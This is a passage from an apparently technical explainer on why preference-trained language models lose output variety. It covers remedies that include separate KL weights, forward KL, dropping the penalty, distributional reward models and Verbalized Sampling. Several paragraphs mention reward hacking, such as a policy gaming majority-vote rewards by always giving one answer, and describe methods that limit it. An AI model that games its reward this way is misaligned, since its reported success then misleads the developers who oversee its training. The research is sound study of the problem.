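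Xiao and colleagues therefore restored the reference term, but only for text to which the reference model gives a probability below a threshold. On Llama-2-7B, with β at 1 and the threshold at 0.3, the mismatch with the reward model's preferences fell from 2.23 to 1.57, but entropy also fell, from 1.05 to 0.79, and the average response grew from 108 tokens to 254.

The coffee joke suggests why entropy fell. If "file", "go" and "break" are complete responses with equal scores and reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the new rule gives "file" and "go" a weight of 1 each and leaves "break" at 0.2. Their probabilities become 0.45, 0.45 and 0.09, so the rarest response loses more than half its share. A method can therefore match raters' preferences better and still make the output less varied. Xiao and colleagues did not measure how typical the responses were under a separate model, and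 their metrics don't show whether the longer responses were better.

Slocum and colleagues weight the two parts of the KL penalty separately, with h for entropy and β for likelihood under the reference. The optimum is the earlier formula for an added entropy bonus, with h in place of β + η, so a larger h evens out the odds between equally good answers. A larger h can also offset typicality bias. If β and the strength of the bias, α, are both 0.1, raising h to 0.2 leaves odds of 10 to 1 unchanged, whereas ordinary training would raise them to 100 to 1.

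At the optimum, raising h has the same effect as raising the temperature of the KL-trained model over complete responses. Ordinary temperature sampling adjusts the probabilities one token at a time, so errors can accumulate. In one example, a story sampled from a DPO model at temperature 1.4 broke down into fragments of code. Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with the separate weights and got more variety at a given quality than by changing the token temperature. Their models were also more accurate on difficult mathematics problems when allowed several attempts.

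A larger h also favours inferior responses if there are many of them. Suppose the bland and distinctive answers both score 1 and have reference probabilities of 20% and 2%, while 1,000 responses that score 0 share the other 78% equally. At the ordinary optimum with β at 0.1, those 1,000 responses together receive 0.016% of the probability. Raising h to 0.2 increases their share to 24%. The weaker pull towards likely text helps the distinctive answer but also makes errors and nonsense more common. Some of that would look like an improvement if only variety were measured.

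### Other measures of distance

Replacing the reverse KL with a different divergence can increase variety in practice. Lanchantin and colleagues cite earlier experiments with DPO in which reverse KL gave the best accuracy and the least variety, while forward KL gave the most variety but lower accuracy. The gains in *The Choice of Divergence* came on problems with checkable answers, where a model allowed several attempts benefits from having different routes to a correct answer, so they are not evidence about conventional prose.

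As GX-Chen and colleagues showed, a forward KL penalty still leaves equally good answers at their reference odds, but it protects much less against strange text. Suppose a string with a reference probability of e⁻⁵⁰ scores one point higher than everything else, and β is 0.1. Its optimal probability is about e⁻⁴⁰ under reverse KL and 90% under forward KL, because the forward penalty depends on how much probability the policy has taken from ordinary text, not on how unlikely the replacement is. A policy might still never find the string in training.

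The forward KL penalty also differs from using forward KL to fit the optimal policy. Fitting encourages the trained policy to cover the optimal policy's full range of outputs, but it requires samples from the optimal policy. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) calls this sampling intractable and instead compares the trained policy's probabilities within a group of samples with probabilities calculated from their rewards. If the rewards favour bland text, a policy that matches those calculated probabilities perfectly will also be bland.

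### Training without a KL penalty

Dropping the KL penalty removes its pull towards likely text, but also its bonus for variety and the main limit on reward hacking. *SAGE* (2026) reports that methods that weaken or remove the penalty can find a wider range of solutions, but often make training unstable, encourage reward hacking or reduce accuracy on the first attempt.

Whether developers take this risk depends largely on how they calculate the reward. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), for example, trains image models against an AI judge that follows written criteria, and keeps a small penalty to preserve the original model's abilities and limit mode collapse.

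| Training | Source of reward | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 and Kimi K3, reasoning and tool use | Often a program that checks answers | None |
| Olmo 3, final stage | Checkable answers | None |
| *Don't Peek at the Answer* | Majority vote among the model's own answers | On the reasoning only |
| *Auto-Rubric as Reward* | AI judge with written criteria | β of 0.01 for generation and 0.02 for editing |
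| Typical training on human preferences in 2026 | Learned score | Yes |

To stop a model from earning majority-vote rewards by always giving the same answer, *Don't Peek at the Answer* removes the reward's direct influence on the answer tokens. It keeps the KL penalty on the reasoning and proves that the penalty for using the reasoning to force a fixed answer grows at least in proportion to the reasoning's length.

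Setting β to zero does not guarantee variety, even with a perfect checker, because Dymetman showed that a binary reward alone does not favour many valid answers over one. An entropy bonus may not be enough to replace the KL penalty. *Beyond Mode Collapse* cites work showing that the bonus can fail once a policy has become confident in an inferior solution.

### Learning who prefers what

A different reward rule cannot recover information that is missing from the preference data. In the example with ten tastes, the reward model has no information about which rater made which choice, so the bland second choice wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues' distributional preference learning trains the reward model to predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. A wide range can reveal hidden context, such as differences between raters.

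The effect on blandness depends on how the developer uses the range. Suppose a distinctive answer is worth 3 to a tenth of raters and 0 to everyone else, while a bland answer is worth 1 to all of them. The bland answer scores higher on average and at any low percentile, while the distinctive one scores higher at the 95th percentile. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a low percentile to make their reward model more resistant to jailbreaks, but the same choice would make a creative-writing model more cautious.

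A reward model could instead take information about the user as an input. If 90% of one group prefer their favourite to the bland answer, the favourite's reward is 2.2 points higher for that group. At β = 0.5, and if the reference model gives both answers equal probability, the policy would give that group its favourite 81 times as often as the bland answer. Different groups would then get different, less bland answers, but a person who asked five times would usually get the same answer each time.

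Dividing the data among groups also makes each group's scores less reliable. If a developer splits 400 comparisons equally among ten groups and learns each group's scores separately, the standard error of an answer's score rises from about 0.1 to about 0.32. At β = 0.1, overestimating a score by 0.32 multiplies the answer's odds by about 24. Sharing information between groups would reduce the error, but might bring back some of the averaging that favoured the bland answer.

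### Asking the finished model for a distribution

Verbalized Sampling, a method from Zhang, Yu and colleagues, works on a model that has already lost variety, without retraining it. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, rather than a single joke, then picks one at random using those probabilities. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model that has lost variety tends to give the most typical response to any prompt, which is a familiar joke when the prompt asks for one joke but a varied list when it asks for several with their probabilities.

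In creative-writing tests, this prompt increased diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 over asking directly. In a model trained on preferences, it recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. Both prompts used the same model weights, so training had not erased all of the variety missing from the direct responses.

The result does not show that two-thirds of the base model's distribution survived. A model can produce five different jokes because the prompt asks for a list, even if the base model would not have written those jokes. The probabilities it reports are also generated text and may differ from its actual token probabilities. The missing third could be lost, or a better prompt might recover some of it.

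Other experiments suggest prompting has limits. Chung and colleagues repeatedly asked GPT-4o for stories very different from its earlier ones, but their much smaller trained models still produced more varied stories. Lanchantin and colleagues found that raising the sampling temperature to get more varied characters sharply reduced quality. Verbalized Sampling did better, and its researchers report no loss of factual accuracy or safety.

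Verbalized Sampling does not change the model's weights, so it gives the model no new chance to learn to exploit a reward. It can still bring out unusual responses that earlier training had made rare for good reason. A user can ask for responses with low stated probabilities, which is a more direct way to avoid typical text than asking for several different answers. But the main results measure how much responses differ from one another, not how far each departs from conventional text.
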